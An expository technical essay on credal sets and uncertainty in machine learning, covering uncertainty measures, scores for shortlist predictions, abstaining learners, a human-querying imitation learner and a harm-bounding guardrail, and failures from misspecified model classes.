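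The near tie gives the same shortlist for a different reason. The data determine the probabilities almost exactly, and they are almost equal. A user who picks A gives up at most 2 percentage points of accuracy by not knowing the true distribution. In the wide overlap, picking A could lose 30 points, since B might have probability 0.60 and A only 0.30. Collecting more data or asking an expert could therefore be well worth the effort in the wide overlap but almost pointless in the near tie.

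A shortlist therefore cannot show whether the doubt comes from ignorance or from chance. A system meant to flag predictions the data don't settle must also report the width of the set. Width alone isn't enough either, because the intervals are also fairly wide in the clear-leader case, where the best answer is not in question.

Γ-maximin can also return a distribution instead of an answer. Löhr and colleagues apply it to sets built from relative likelihood in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, where the threshold α controls how pessimistic the system is. As α approaches 0, the rule becomes Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which guards against the worst outcome regardless of the data. When the aim is to keep the average logarithmic loss low, Γ-maximin selects the most evenly spread distribution in the set. This is (0.44, 0.44, 0.12) for the wide overlap and (0.50, 0.50)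 for the near tie. These outputs suit a cautious decision, but each is a single distribution and no longer shows how wide the set was.

### Measuring the width

Many measures of a credal set's width start from Shannon entropy, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which describes how spread out one distribution is. It is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. A common scheme takes the highest entropy of any distribution in the set as total uncertainty, the lowest as aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference as epistemic uncertainty.

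Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in a credal set measures uncertainty about how random the outcome is, whereas a user wants to know how uncertain the answer is. Entropy changes quickly near probabilities of 0 and 1 and hardly at all near 1/2. If the probability of heads lies between 0.8 and 1, heads is the best answer under every distribution in the set, yet the gap is 0.72 bits. If it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, an equally wide interval, the best answer is unknown, but the gap is only 0.03 bits.

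The highest entropy in a credal set reaches its maximum whenever the set contains the uniform distribution, so a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known have the same "total" uncertainty. The lowest entropy for the unknown coin is 0, which would mean that it has no aleatoric uncertainty, but someone who knows nothing about a coin doesn't know how random it is. Hüllermeier and colleagues suggest treating the lowest entropy as a lower bound on the randomness. This seems right, but it means that the gap between the two entropies can include some aleatoric uncertainty.

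For two answers, they propose a simpler split. If the probability of one answer lies between a and b, then

min(1 − a, b) = min(a, 1 − b) + (b − a)

where the left side is total uncertainty, the first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, and the width b − a is epistemic uncertainty. The near tie has a total of 0.51, made up of 0.49 from chance and 0.02 from ignorance. A coin about which nothing is known has a total of 1, all from ignorance. The aleatoric term is again a lower bound, the smallest error rate that any distribution in the set allows for the best answer.

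González-García and colleagues extend this to any number of answers with the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any combination of answers. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is half the largest such distance within the set:

EU = ¼ · max over p, q in the set of Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

In the wide overlap, the distributions (0.65, 0.25, 0.10) and (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) are as far apart as any two in the set, so EU = ¼ · (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.175. With only two possible answers, EU is (b − a)/2, where a and b are the lowest and highest probabilities the set gives to one of them. For an ensemble, a program can find EU just by comparing each pair of members.

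| Prediction | Average interval width | Total-variation measure | Entropy gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leader | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Wide overlap | 0.26 | 0.175 | 0.27 |
| Near tie | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

The near tie is narrow by all three measures. But the entropy gap is almost the same for the clear leader and the wide overlap, while the total-variation measure is 75% higher for the wide overlap. Both Hüllermeier and colleagues and González-García and colleagues found that the entropy gap did worse than direct measures of width when programs had to abstain on their most uncertain cases.

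Average interval width, which Löhr and colleagues use to define efficiency, has a different weakness: it shrinks when irrelevant labels are added. Suppose an image classifier with 1,000 possible labels is uncertain between two of them. Those two have intervals 0.35 wide, and the other intervals have almost no width. The average width is about 0.0007, so the efficiency is above 0.999 and the prediction looks almost perfectly precise. The total-variation measure stays near 0.175, because adding irrelevant labels doesn't bring the two distributions closer together.

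The total-variation measure depends entirely on the most extreme members of an ensemble. If nine models give A a probability of 0.9 and one badly trained model gives it 0.1, the measure is 0.4, the same as if five models had given 0.9 and five had given 0.1. González-García and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and attribute it to a set that misrepresents the uncertainty. That explanation is fair, but a user of a deployed system still needs a way to tell which of the two situations produced the number.

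Their measure of total uncertainty, one minus the highest lower probability, links width to abstention. If abstaining earns a fixed reward r, Γ-maximin answers exactly when this total is below 1 − r. The total is 0.70 for the wide overlap and 0.51 for the near tie, so a program using this rule with r = 0.5 would abstain on both. To explain why it abstained in each case, the program would also need the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

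### What a shortlist is worth

Levi treated the choice between committing and suspending judgement as a trade between information and the risk of error. In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), he supposed that an inquirer wants to rule out as many answers as possible without ruling out the true one. With n possible answers of equal interest, ruling out one of them provides 1/n of the available information. Let q, between 0 and 1, be the value of complete information relative to avoiding error. It pays to rule out an answer if

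p(answer) < q / n

A bold inquirer has q near 1, and a cautious one has q near 0. With a credal set, an answer is safe to rule out only if every distribution in the set puts its probability below the rejection threshold, so the test uses the answer's upper probability.

In the wide overlap case, the upper probability of C is 0.12, so an inquirer rules C out if q is above 0.36. In the clear leader case, even the boldest inquirer, whose threshold is 1/3, keeps B, because its upper probability is 0.35. A is the better bet under every distribution in the set, but some distributions make B too probable to dismiss. Someone can sensibly bet on A without believing that B is false, so a medical system might recommend one treatment while keeping two diagnoses open.

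To compare programs that give shortlists with programs that give single answers, researchers need a number for the value of a correct shortlist. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011), in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, derive one from a betting game. The bookmaker accepts only single answers and pays 1 for a right one. A program with k answers on its list can pick one of them at random, which wins 1/k on average whenever the list contains the truth, whichever answer on the list is true. No other way of picking guarantees as much. A list of k answers therefore scores

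x = 1/k if it contains the true answer, and 0 otherwise

This score, called discounted accuracy, gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose there are two possible diseases, and one physician always lists both while another always names one at random. Both average 0.5, even though the first physician's answer always includes the true disease.

Zaffalon and colleagues argue that the difference lies in the variability. The physician who lists both diseases scores exactly 0.5 every time, and the one who guesses scores 1 or 0. A patient who dislikes risk prefers the steady score. To represent this, they apply a utility function that increases with x but flattens out, and their 2012 journal version, *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, likewise separates an objective component from the user's aversion to risk. Two versions have become standard:

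u65(x) = 1.6x − 0.6x²

u80(x) = 2.2x − 1.2x²

Both u65 and u80 give 1 for a correct single answer and 0 for an error. A list of two that includes the correct answer scores 0.65 under u65 and 0.80 under u80. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) uses the same range. A list of three that includes the correct answer scores 0.47 under u65 and 0.60 under u80.

In the near tie, the shortlist always contains the truth, so it scores 0.65 under u65, while naming A scores between 0.49 and 0.51. In general, a shortlist of A and B beats naming A under u65 when

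0.65 · (p(A) + p(B)) > p(A)

which means that A must have less than 65% of the probability that the two answers share. In the wide overlap this depends on the distribution. At (0.44, 0.44, 0.12) the shortlist scores 0.57 and naming A scores 0.44. At (0.65, 0.25, 0.10) the shortlist scores 0.585 and naming A scores 0.65. Under u80 the shortlist wins for every distribution in the set.

The choice of utility can decide which classifier looks better. On small samples from a chess-endgame dataset, Zaffalon and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier was right on 59% to 65% of the cases where a credal classifier listed both answers. The credal classifier came out slightly ahead when each of those lists earned a credit of 0.65, but it would have been slightly behind with 0.60, which the researchers also considered reasonable.

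The argument from risk is also weaker when what matters is the total over many questions. A patient cares about one diagnosis, but an online trader cares about the day's total, in which good and bad guesses mostly cancel out. For one logarithmic utility function, by Zaffalon and colleagues' approximation, the advantage of always listing both of two answers over guessing is about 0.06 for a single question and 0.005 for a hundred. A company that answers millions of questions might therefore see little value in shortlists, even though each of its users would want them.

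u65 and u80 reward hedging against chance as much as hedging against ignorance of the probabilities. Suppose the exact distribution over classes A, B and C is known to be (0.45, 0.35, 0.20). Under u65, naming A has an expected score of 0.45, listing A and B scores 0.52, and listing all three scores 0.47. The best output is the shortlist of A and B, even though the distribution is known. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) takes this approach, choosing the list with the highest expected utility under a single estimated distribution. A good u65 score therefore shows that a credal classifier's shortlists are useful, but a fair test of its credal set compares it with an ordinary classifier that can also give shortlists.

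Other scores let the user adjust the trade-off further. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) scores a list by adding up the rewards of its answers and discounting for its length, which allows for some errors being worse than others. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) lets users set the balance between accuracy and precision when they compare whole models. With any of these scores, users must still choose the balance, because it depends on how bad a missed diagnosis or an unhelpful answer would be in their application.

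### Why no score makes honest sets pay

A forecast that gives a single probability can be scored so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports a probability r of rain receives a penalty of (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it stays dry. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 minimises the expected penalty only by reporting 0.6. A score with this property is called strictly proper. Training a neural network with a strictly proper score, such as the logarithmic loss, pushes its outputs toward the true probabilities without anyone having to know them.

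Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for forecasts that give lower and upper probabilities. Singh and colleagues proved a version for credal sets. They require an honest report to do at least as well as any other under every distribution the forecaster considers plausible, and the only scoring rules that meet this requirement give every report the same score.

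Suppose someone extends the Brier score to intervals so that honest reporting is always best. A forecaster who believes the probability is exactly 0.6 must not be able to lower their expected penalty by reporting [0, 1]. If a forecaster believes only that the probability lies in [0, 1], reporting a single number must not give a lower expected penalty under any probability in that interval. Since 0.6 is in the interval, the reports 0.6 and [0, 1] must have the same expected penalty when the probability is 0.6. Likewise, the reports p and [0, 1] must have the same expected penalty when the probability is p, for every p in the interval.

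The expected penalty for reporting the exact probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. The report [0, 1] has only two possible penalties, one for rain and one for no rain, so its expected penalty is linear in p. To match p(1 − p) when p is 0 or 1, both penalties must be 0, but then the expected penalty when p is 0.5 is also 0 instead of 0.25. Therefore no such extension exists.

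Attempts to get around this tend to favour one extreme. If a program receives the penalty of the best distribution in its set, reporting [0, 1] always gets a penalty of zero, so the program learns to report [0, 1] every time. If it receives the penalty of the worst, the interval [0.4, 0.6] always gets 0.36 while the single number 0.5 gets 0.25, so it learns false precision. A developer can add a penalty for width to balance the two, but the size of that penalty then determines how wide the sets become.

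This is an obstacle to training a network directly to report honest sets. Methods based on relative likelihood avoid it by training each model with an ordinary proper score and then building the set by a fixed rule. A person must still choose α, though, and no proper score can be used afterwards to identify which choice was honest. Löhr and colleagues report coverage and efficiency separately, which fits this situation well. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also use the theorem against the philosopher Jim Joyce, who held both that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that they should be imprecise.

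Singh and colleagues reply that the user of a forecast can help elicit an honest interval. Suppose the user announces that they will reduce any interval to its midpoint and pay the forecaster according to the midpoint's Brier score. A forecaster who believes [0.5, 0.7] and adopts the same rule wants the midpoint to be 0.6. But [0.6, 0.6] and [0.2, 1] also have that midpoint, so the payment gives the forecaster no reason to report the width they believe.

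The solution is for the user to pick the rule at random after the forecaster reports. The user draws a weight w between 0 and 1 and acts on w · lower + (1 − w) · upper. The forecaster knows the distribution of w but not its value, and judges each possible draw by applying the same weight to their own beliefs. The report must therefore give the right number for every w, and only [0.5, 0.7] does that, so the resulting score is strictly proper for sets.

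The scheme requires that the user's best action be different for every distribution. A user who only decides whether to carry an umbrella learns little more than which side of some cut-off the forecast is on. Singh and colleagues leave the scheme's use in machine learning to future work, and applying it directly would fail because ordinary training labels come from one true distribution. If a developer used the randomised score as a training loss, the loss would be lowest when every weighted number equalled the true probability, so both ends of the interval would move to that probability. The scheme therefore wouldn't train a network to form a set, although it gives a forecaster who already holds one a reason to reveal it.

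Schervish and colleagues keep an ordinary strictly proper score but ask for every single-number forecast that a decision rule allows under it. If the forecaster considers only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 plausible, E-admissibility allows exactly those two forecasts, so it recovers the set. Maximality allows everything from 0.3 to 0.7. Γ-maximin with the Brier score allows only 0.5, and for any other set it allows either 0.5 or the plausible probability nearest to it, so a forecaster who uses that rule reveals almost nothing about the set's width. Recovering the set this way doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because no score is applied to the collection of forecasts as a whole. For the same reason, a training algorithm has nothing to optimise.

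## Proofs about learners that abstain when plausible models disagree

Although no scoring rule can train a program to report honest credal sets, a program that builds its set by a fixed rule can still have guarantees. Several lines of theorems are about programs that keep every model the data have not ruled out, answer where the remaining models agree, and otherwise abstain or ask a person. If the true model is among them, any answer they all share is also the true model's answer. A program that always abstains never errs either, so a useful theorem has to show both that the true model stays in the set and that disagreement becomes rare.

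### Counting the "don't know"s

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) let an adversary choose the inputs, which arrive one at a time. For each input, the program must output either an answer within ε of the truth or "don't know", in which case it receives the outcome. The program fails if any answer is off by more than ε. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed bound.

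For a finite class of N models and outcomes without noise, the learner says "don't know" at most N − 1 times. Each time, at least two remaining models disagree, so the outcome eliminates at least one of them, and it never eliminates the true one.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one guest starts fights and another, if present, prevents them. With three guests, Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. Suppose that Ben starts the fights and Ann prevents them:

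| Night | In the bar | Pairs predicting a fight | Outcome | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 of 6 | No fight | 4 |
| 2 | Ann, Ben | 1 of 4 | No fight | 3 |
| 3 | Ann, Cal | 1 of 3 | No fight | 2 |
| 4 | Ben | 1 of 2 | Fight | 1 |

The program outputs "don't know" on all four nights, one fewer than the bound of five, and answers correctly on every night after that. If all three guests had come on the first night, it could have predicted peace without any data, because the peacemaker, whoever it was, would have been there.

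With 30 guests there are 870 pairs, so the program outputs "don't know" at most 869 times. This bound is high mostly because the program may not make mistakes. If it may make one, it can give the majority answer whenever at most 29 remaining pairs disagree, and output "don't know" otherwise. Each "don't know" eliminates at least 30 pairs, and a mistake leaves at most 29, so the program outputs "don't know" fewer than 60 times. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes relaxed versions of this kind, and treats the version that bans mistakes as a case in which the penalty for a mistake is infinitely larger than the penalty for abstaining.

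For some classes, a program that is banned from guessing can abstain far more often than a guessing program makes mistakes. Suppose the answer is "yes" exactly when every feature in some unknown subset of n features is present. A program that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that may not guess can have to answer "don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times.

Guessing is risky too, because a program may never discover its error. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a program learns road costs by driving a route that costs 13. Its best-fitting estimate for an untried route is 14, so it never takes that route and never learns that the true cost is 12. A program that treats the cost as undetermined has a reason to try the route.

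The program has to abstain more often when outcomes are noisy, because one outcome no longer refutes a model. Their bound, (1/2ε²) · ln(2/δ), allows it to answer "don't know" up to 738 times while learning to predict a coin's probability of heads to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. When several models predict different probabilities, the program adds up each model's squared errors on the inputs where they differ, and discards a model once its total is reliably higher than another's. If two predictions are close enough, it answers with their midpoint. It therefore abstains when the plausible probabilities vary widely, and not merely because the outcome is random.

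### Learning from one batch of examples

Many deployed classifiers learn from a fixed training set and get no corrections afterwards. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analysed the rule for that case. They assume that training examples and later inputs come independently from the same distribution, and that a model in the class produces every label without noise. The program answers only when every model that fits all m training examples gives the same label. It then never errs, and with probability at least 1 − δ, for a class of N models,

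answer rate ≥ 1 − (N · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

If a group of models disagrees on more than a fraction ε of inputs, a training example from those inputs rules out at least one model in the group. The whole group therefore remains after m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). There are at most 2^N groups, so the probability that any such group remains is at most 2^N · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

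No program that guarantees zero error can answer more often than one that abstains only when the remaining models disagree. If a program answered an input on which two of these models disagree, either could be the true one, so the answer could be wrong.

For a class of 870 models and δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that the learner answers at least 39% of inputs after 1,000 examples and 94% after 10,000. By the standard bound for learners that always answer, any model that fits the 1,000 examples has an error rate of at most about 1%. Avoiding those errors could thus mean abstaining on 61% of inputs. The bounds differ because the standard one depends on the logarithm of the number of models, while the abstention bound depends on the number itself. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that in the worst case the abstention bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

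For infinite classes the guarantee can disappear. Suppose the models are straight lines that separate two classes of points, and the points lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other. Each new point sticks out slightly beyond the straight line joining its neighbours, so some line that fits all the training data puts that point in the other class. The program therefore abstains on every new input, however many examples it has. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that abstention shrinks toward zero in a more favourable case, when the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, though the bound gets worse quickly as the number of features grows.

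The rule is easy to compute when each model separates the two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The program adds the new input to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, and abstains if it can separate the classes both times.

### Asking a person when plausible models differ

Probabilistic models usually give every outcome some chance, so a learner needs a threshold for discarding models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use such a threshold to decide when a program that imitates a person should ask that person what to do. The program acts in an environment that never resets, so an early mistake can have permanent effects. It starts with a finite or countable class of models of the person, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the person chooses an action.

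The program ranks the models by posterior weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then takes the lowest probability that any model in the set gives to that action, and acts with those probabilities. Because the models disagree, these lower probabilities add up to less than 1, and the program asks the person with the remaining probability q:

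q = 1 − Σ (lower probability of each action)

If three plausible models gave three actions the probabilities in the football table, the lower probabilities would be 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so the program would ask 30% of the time. If every model predicted that the person chooses by tossing a fair coin, q would be 0, and the program would choose by a fair coin toss without asking.

Write w* for the prior weight of the true model of the person. Cohen and colleagues prove that

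probability that the set always contains the true model ≥ 1 − α/w*

The proof uses the quantity 1 divided by the true model's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w* and, on average, never rises as data arrive. Because this quantity is also non-negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w*. The true model stays in the set until the quantity passes 1/α.

The argument also applies to relative likelihood. In a class of N models with equal prior weights, a model's relative likelihood is at least as large as its posterior weight, so the relative-likelihood set also contains the true model at every step with probability at least 1 − αN. For 870 models, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00006, far lower than the 0.15 that Wilks' theorem suggests for one parameter. Thresholds well below 0.15 are sometimes necessary, as in Birnbaum's example of a number-printing machine,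 where α must be at most 0.01.

Cohen and colleagues also bound how often the program asks. With |A| possible actions,

expected sum of q³ over all time ≤ |A| · (24/w* + 12) / α³

When plausible models disagree about an action, the person's choice tends to shift weight away from the wrong ones, so a Bayesian learner can accumulate only a finite total of squared disagreement. The program sees the person's choice only when it asks, which happens with probability q, and this extra factor of q means that the bound is on the sum of q³ instead of q². Since that sum is finite, asking must become rare.

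In a toy experiment, the program took over restaurant recommendations for three fussy clients of a travel agency. The class contained 531,441 models of the clients' tastes, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, the program asked an average of about 487 times. No client quit in any of 20 runs. With equal prior weights, the theorem's bound on the number of times the program asks is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which does not rule out asking at every step. The experimental result is much more encouraging than the bound, but the true model was in the class and the clients' tastes had a simple structure.

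A further theorem concerns rare disasters. As long as the set contains the true model, the probability that the program chooses any given action by itself is at most the probability that the person would choose it. Asking adds at most q times the person's probability, so the total is at most (1 + q) times the person's. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that events that are sufficiently unlikely when the person acts stay unlikely when the program does, provided the environment does not react differently to the two. The bound is again very loose. In the toy experiment, it would be informative only for events whose probability when the person acts is below roughly e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

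Users also have to choose α without knowing w*. Cohen and colleagues give no general method for estimating w*, and they acknowledge that in many settings no model in the class will match a real person exactly.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A guardrail that blocks dangerous actions needs an upper probability, because the risk lies in underestimating harm. Averaging over theories can hide a danger. If an action is safe under nine of ten equally plausible theories and has a 90% chance of harm under the tenth, the average is only 9%, even if the tenth theory is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

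The first theorem applies when observations are independent draws from one distribution. The learner picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the largest posterior weight, another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm, so the chosen theory's prediction is an upper bound on the harm the true theory predicts. The theorem does not bound the number of observations needed to reach that point.

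If the agent's own actions affect what it observes, that assumption fails. Bengio and colleagues then use the same set as Cohen and colleagues, now made of theories about the world. If α < δ · w*, where w* is the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

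This follows directly from the proof that the set keeps the true theory.

The experiment tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features, and its average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. The machine explodes if a single payout is too high, which mimics a conflict between profit and safety. Each setting had 10,000 games of up to 25 turns.

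With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions and rewards were both low. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail based on the Bayesian average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. A 95% guarantee for 1,024 equally weighted theories requires α below 0.00005, which made the guardrail too cautious to be of much use. With large α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The experiment therefore supports the theorem but gives little reason to prefer this guardrail to one based on the Bayesian average.

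Repeated risks also accumulate even when the bound on each one is accurate. A guardrail that used the true probabilities still allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per turn, because 25 turns at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

The set has a clearer advantage when the data cannot distinguish two theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, both fit the data equally well, so their relative weights stay the same as in the prior. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then block an action that would disable the sensor.

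Bengio and colleagues could list all 1,024 theories, but a realistic system could not. They note that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, and that finding the most pessimistic theory requires a new search for each action. They give no bound on how often the guardrail would block harmless actions.

### Matching the best model in the class

All these guarantees require the true model to be in the class. Li and colleagues left the case where it isn't as an open problem, and *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) calls the requirement a major limitation of their framework. El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped the requirement for selective classification in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), but their guarantee is weaker. Whenever the program answers, it gives the same label as the model in the class with the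 lowest true error rate. If that model is wrong on 30% of the inputs the program answers, the program is also wrong on 30% of them.

The program keeps every model whose training error is within 2σ of the lowest, and answers where they all agree. The margin comes from

σ = 2 · √( 2 · (d · ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)) / m )

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. By a standard theorem, the training error and true error of every model in the class differ by at most σ, with high probability. The best model's training error is therefore at most σ above its true error. Its true error is no higher than that of the model with the lowest training error, which is at most σ above that model's training error. Adding the two gaps puts the best model within 2σ, so it stays in the set.

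This resembles a likelihood threshold, with training errors in place of log-likelihood, but the margin is much wider. With α = 0.15, the total log-likelihood may fall by 1.9, however many examples there are. For straight lines in a plane (d = 3) with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error rate may be 33 percentage points above the minimum, or about 3,300 extra errors. Even with a million examples, the margin is 4 points. It is this wide because the guarantee holds for any distribution and doesn't need the true model to be in the class.

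In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (2015), Wiener and El-Yaniv give a fuller analysis of how often the program abstains:

abstention rate ≤ B · θ · (4σ)^β

The disagreement coefficient θ measures how quickly the disputed region grows as models move away from the best one. For models that place a single cut-off on a line, θ = 2, because other models can lie on either side of the best one. For many classes of models, however, θ is infinite. The constants B and β describe how clearly the best model outperforms the others, and β = 1 is the easiest case. If a true cut-off exists and noise flips a tenth of the labels at random, β = 1 and B = 1.25. In that case, with a million examples and δ = 0.05, the program abstains on at most 13% of inputs.

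*The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) removed the need for B and β by using a margin that is narrower when the best model makes few errors. Its bound on abstention includes a term roughly proportional to the best model's error rate, so abstention need not fall to zero with more data. The paper also proved that abstention falls this quickly if and only if a program that requests labels only for disputed inputs can learn with exponentially fewer labels.

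Computing the set is hard because even finding the model with the fewest training errors is hard when labels are noisy. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that a program can at least avoid searching the whole set. For each new input, it fits the best model, refits it with the opposite label forced on that input, and abstains if the training error rises by no more than 2σ. This is the same idea as profile likelihood, which scores a prediction by the best model that makes it.

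They approximated this test with support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on six medical datasets with 100 training examples each. At that size 2σ exceeds 100%, so a learner following the theorem's rule would keep every model and always abstain. They instead ranked the inputs by how much the training error rose and abstained on those with the smallest rise. On five datasets this gave fewer errors than the usual method, which abstains on inputs close to the decision boundary, and on the sixth the two were about equal. On a diabetes dataset, the usual method never got below 8% error, while the new ranking reached zero as it abstained more. The results support using disagreement as a practical signal of doubt, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover a program that uses the ranking without the theorem's threshold.

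## Theory of failure: model classes that are too narrow or too rich

A likelihood threshold compares each model only with others in the same class, so it cannot correct a bad choice of class. A class that is too narrow can produce a small credal set that is wrong everywhere, while one that is too rich can produce a set that contains every possible prediction.

### One probability for two kinds of coin

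Suppose a box holds equal numbers of red and blue coins. Red coins land heads with probability 0.2 and blue coins with probability 0.8. A program sees each coin's colour, but every model in its class assigns the same probability of heads to both colours. The program observes 500 tosses of each colour, with 100 heads from the red coins and 400 from the blue.

The best-fitting constant is 0.5, and a constant h has relative likelihood (4h(1 − h))⁵⁰⁰. With α = 0.15, the plausible constants run from 0.47 to 0.53. The program gives this interval for every coin, with an efficiency of 0.94, but the interval is always wrong, so coverage is 0.

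More data narrow the interval but don't move it toward the true values. After ten tosses in the same proportions, the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.78, which already excludes both true values. After 100,000 tosses, it runs from 0.497 to 0.503. Lowering α is not a practical remedy, because after 1,000 tosses the constant 0.2 has a relative likelihood of about 10⁻⁹⁷.

The interval is a good estimate of the share of all tosses from the box that land heads. It is wrong only as a prediction for a particular coin. The user can't detect this error from the relative likelihood, because the best constant gets a relative likelihood of 1 however badly it fits. A model with a separate probability for each colour would make the data about 10⁸⁴ times as likely as the best constant does, but it is outside the class and so doesn't affect the relative likelihood.

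The economist Halbert White proved the general result in 1982. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of a model h tends to a constant minus KL(p*‖h), the divergence of the model from the true distribution p*. The maximum-likelihood model therefore tends to the model in the class with the smallest divergence, whether or not that model is any good. If h° is that closest model and no other model ties with it, then for large n

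γ(h) ≈ exp(−n · [KL(p*‖h) − KL(p*‖h°)])

so every other model eventually falls below any fixed threshold, and the set closes in on h°.

This applies to neural networks that are too small. *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* (Rynkiewicz, 2010) considers networks that add up the outputs of simple functions called hidden units. If a network has fewer units than the true function needs, its log-likelihood per example stays below the true model's by a fixed amount, however much data it is trained on.

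A class can also be too narrow in the kinds of randomness it allows. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, describe a self-driving car whose lane splits in two. If the model uses a single bell curve for the right steering angle, it predicts the average of the two directions and steers the car between the lanes. Training an ensemble of such models does not help, because every member also uses a single bell curve.

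### Bias that looks like chance

For the red and blue coins, the two-answer split that Hüllermeier and colleagues proposed gives 0.47 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.06 for epistemic uncertainty. Someone who knew the probability for each colour would be wrong only 20% of the time. The aleatoric figure should be a lower bound on that error rate, but it is more than twice as high. Most of the apparent chance comes from the program's failure to use the colour, so a user would wrongly conclude that the coins are close to fair and that more information would hardly help.

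Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that widely used methods for measuring epistemic uncertainty share this fault. They consider networks that predict a number by giving a mean and a variance for each input. On average, the variance that such a network learns is

learned variance = true noise variance + (true mean − predicted mean)²

If the network's predicted mean is systematically wrong, its noise estimate includes the error. These methods measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the predicted means differ between models, so it can stay low when the models are all wrong in the same way.

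One simulation uses a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where they are very noisy. An ensemble of ten networks failed to fit the oscillations. Its estimates for that region showed substantial noise and little epistemic uncertainty, even though nearly all of its error there came from the poor fit.

Jiménez and colleagues measured how much the predictions depended on the data and the training run by drawing 20 fresh datasets and training ten networks on each. With 100 examples per dataset, the variance across all 200 networks was 0.041, while the ensemble's estimate was 0.007. The ensemble's members are all trained on the same data, so their disagreement reflects random differences in training but not the variation that a different dataset would cause. The ensemble's mean was also off by 0.147 on average. The square of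 that error is about 0.02, three times the ensemble's estimate of epistemic variance. With 500 examples per dataset, the estimated variance fell to 0.004, but the mean was still off by 0.100 on average.

At 100 examples, five of the eight methods they tested underestimated the epistemic variance that the 200 networks showed. The other three overestimated it, two of them by a factor of at least 50. None of the eight was a credal method, but a credal set built from an ensemble also gets its width from disagreement between its members.

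The networks in this simulation had four layers of 100 units, which in principle is enough to fit a complicated curve closely. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the bias to limited data and to regularisation, meaning methods that stop a network from fitting noise, such as ending training early or penalising large weights. A flexible network can therefore behave like a narrow model class when training restricts the functions it will produce. The researchers recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, for example with held-out data.

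### One probability for every coin

The obvious repair for the coins is to allow a separate probability for each colour. But a designer who doesn't know that colour is what matters might go further. Suppose every coin also has a serial number, the program has seen each coin tossed once, and the class allows a separate probability for every coin. With α = 0.15, the three classes give these intervals for a new coin from the same box:

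| Model class | New red coin (truth 0.2) | New blue coin (truth 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| One constant | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| One probability per colour | 0.17 to 0.24 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| One probability per coin | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The class that gives each coin's serial number its own probability contains the true model, but tosses of other coins place no limit on a new coin's probability. The interval for a new coin therefore runs from 0 to 1, which gives perfect coverage but no efficiency.

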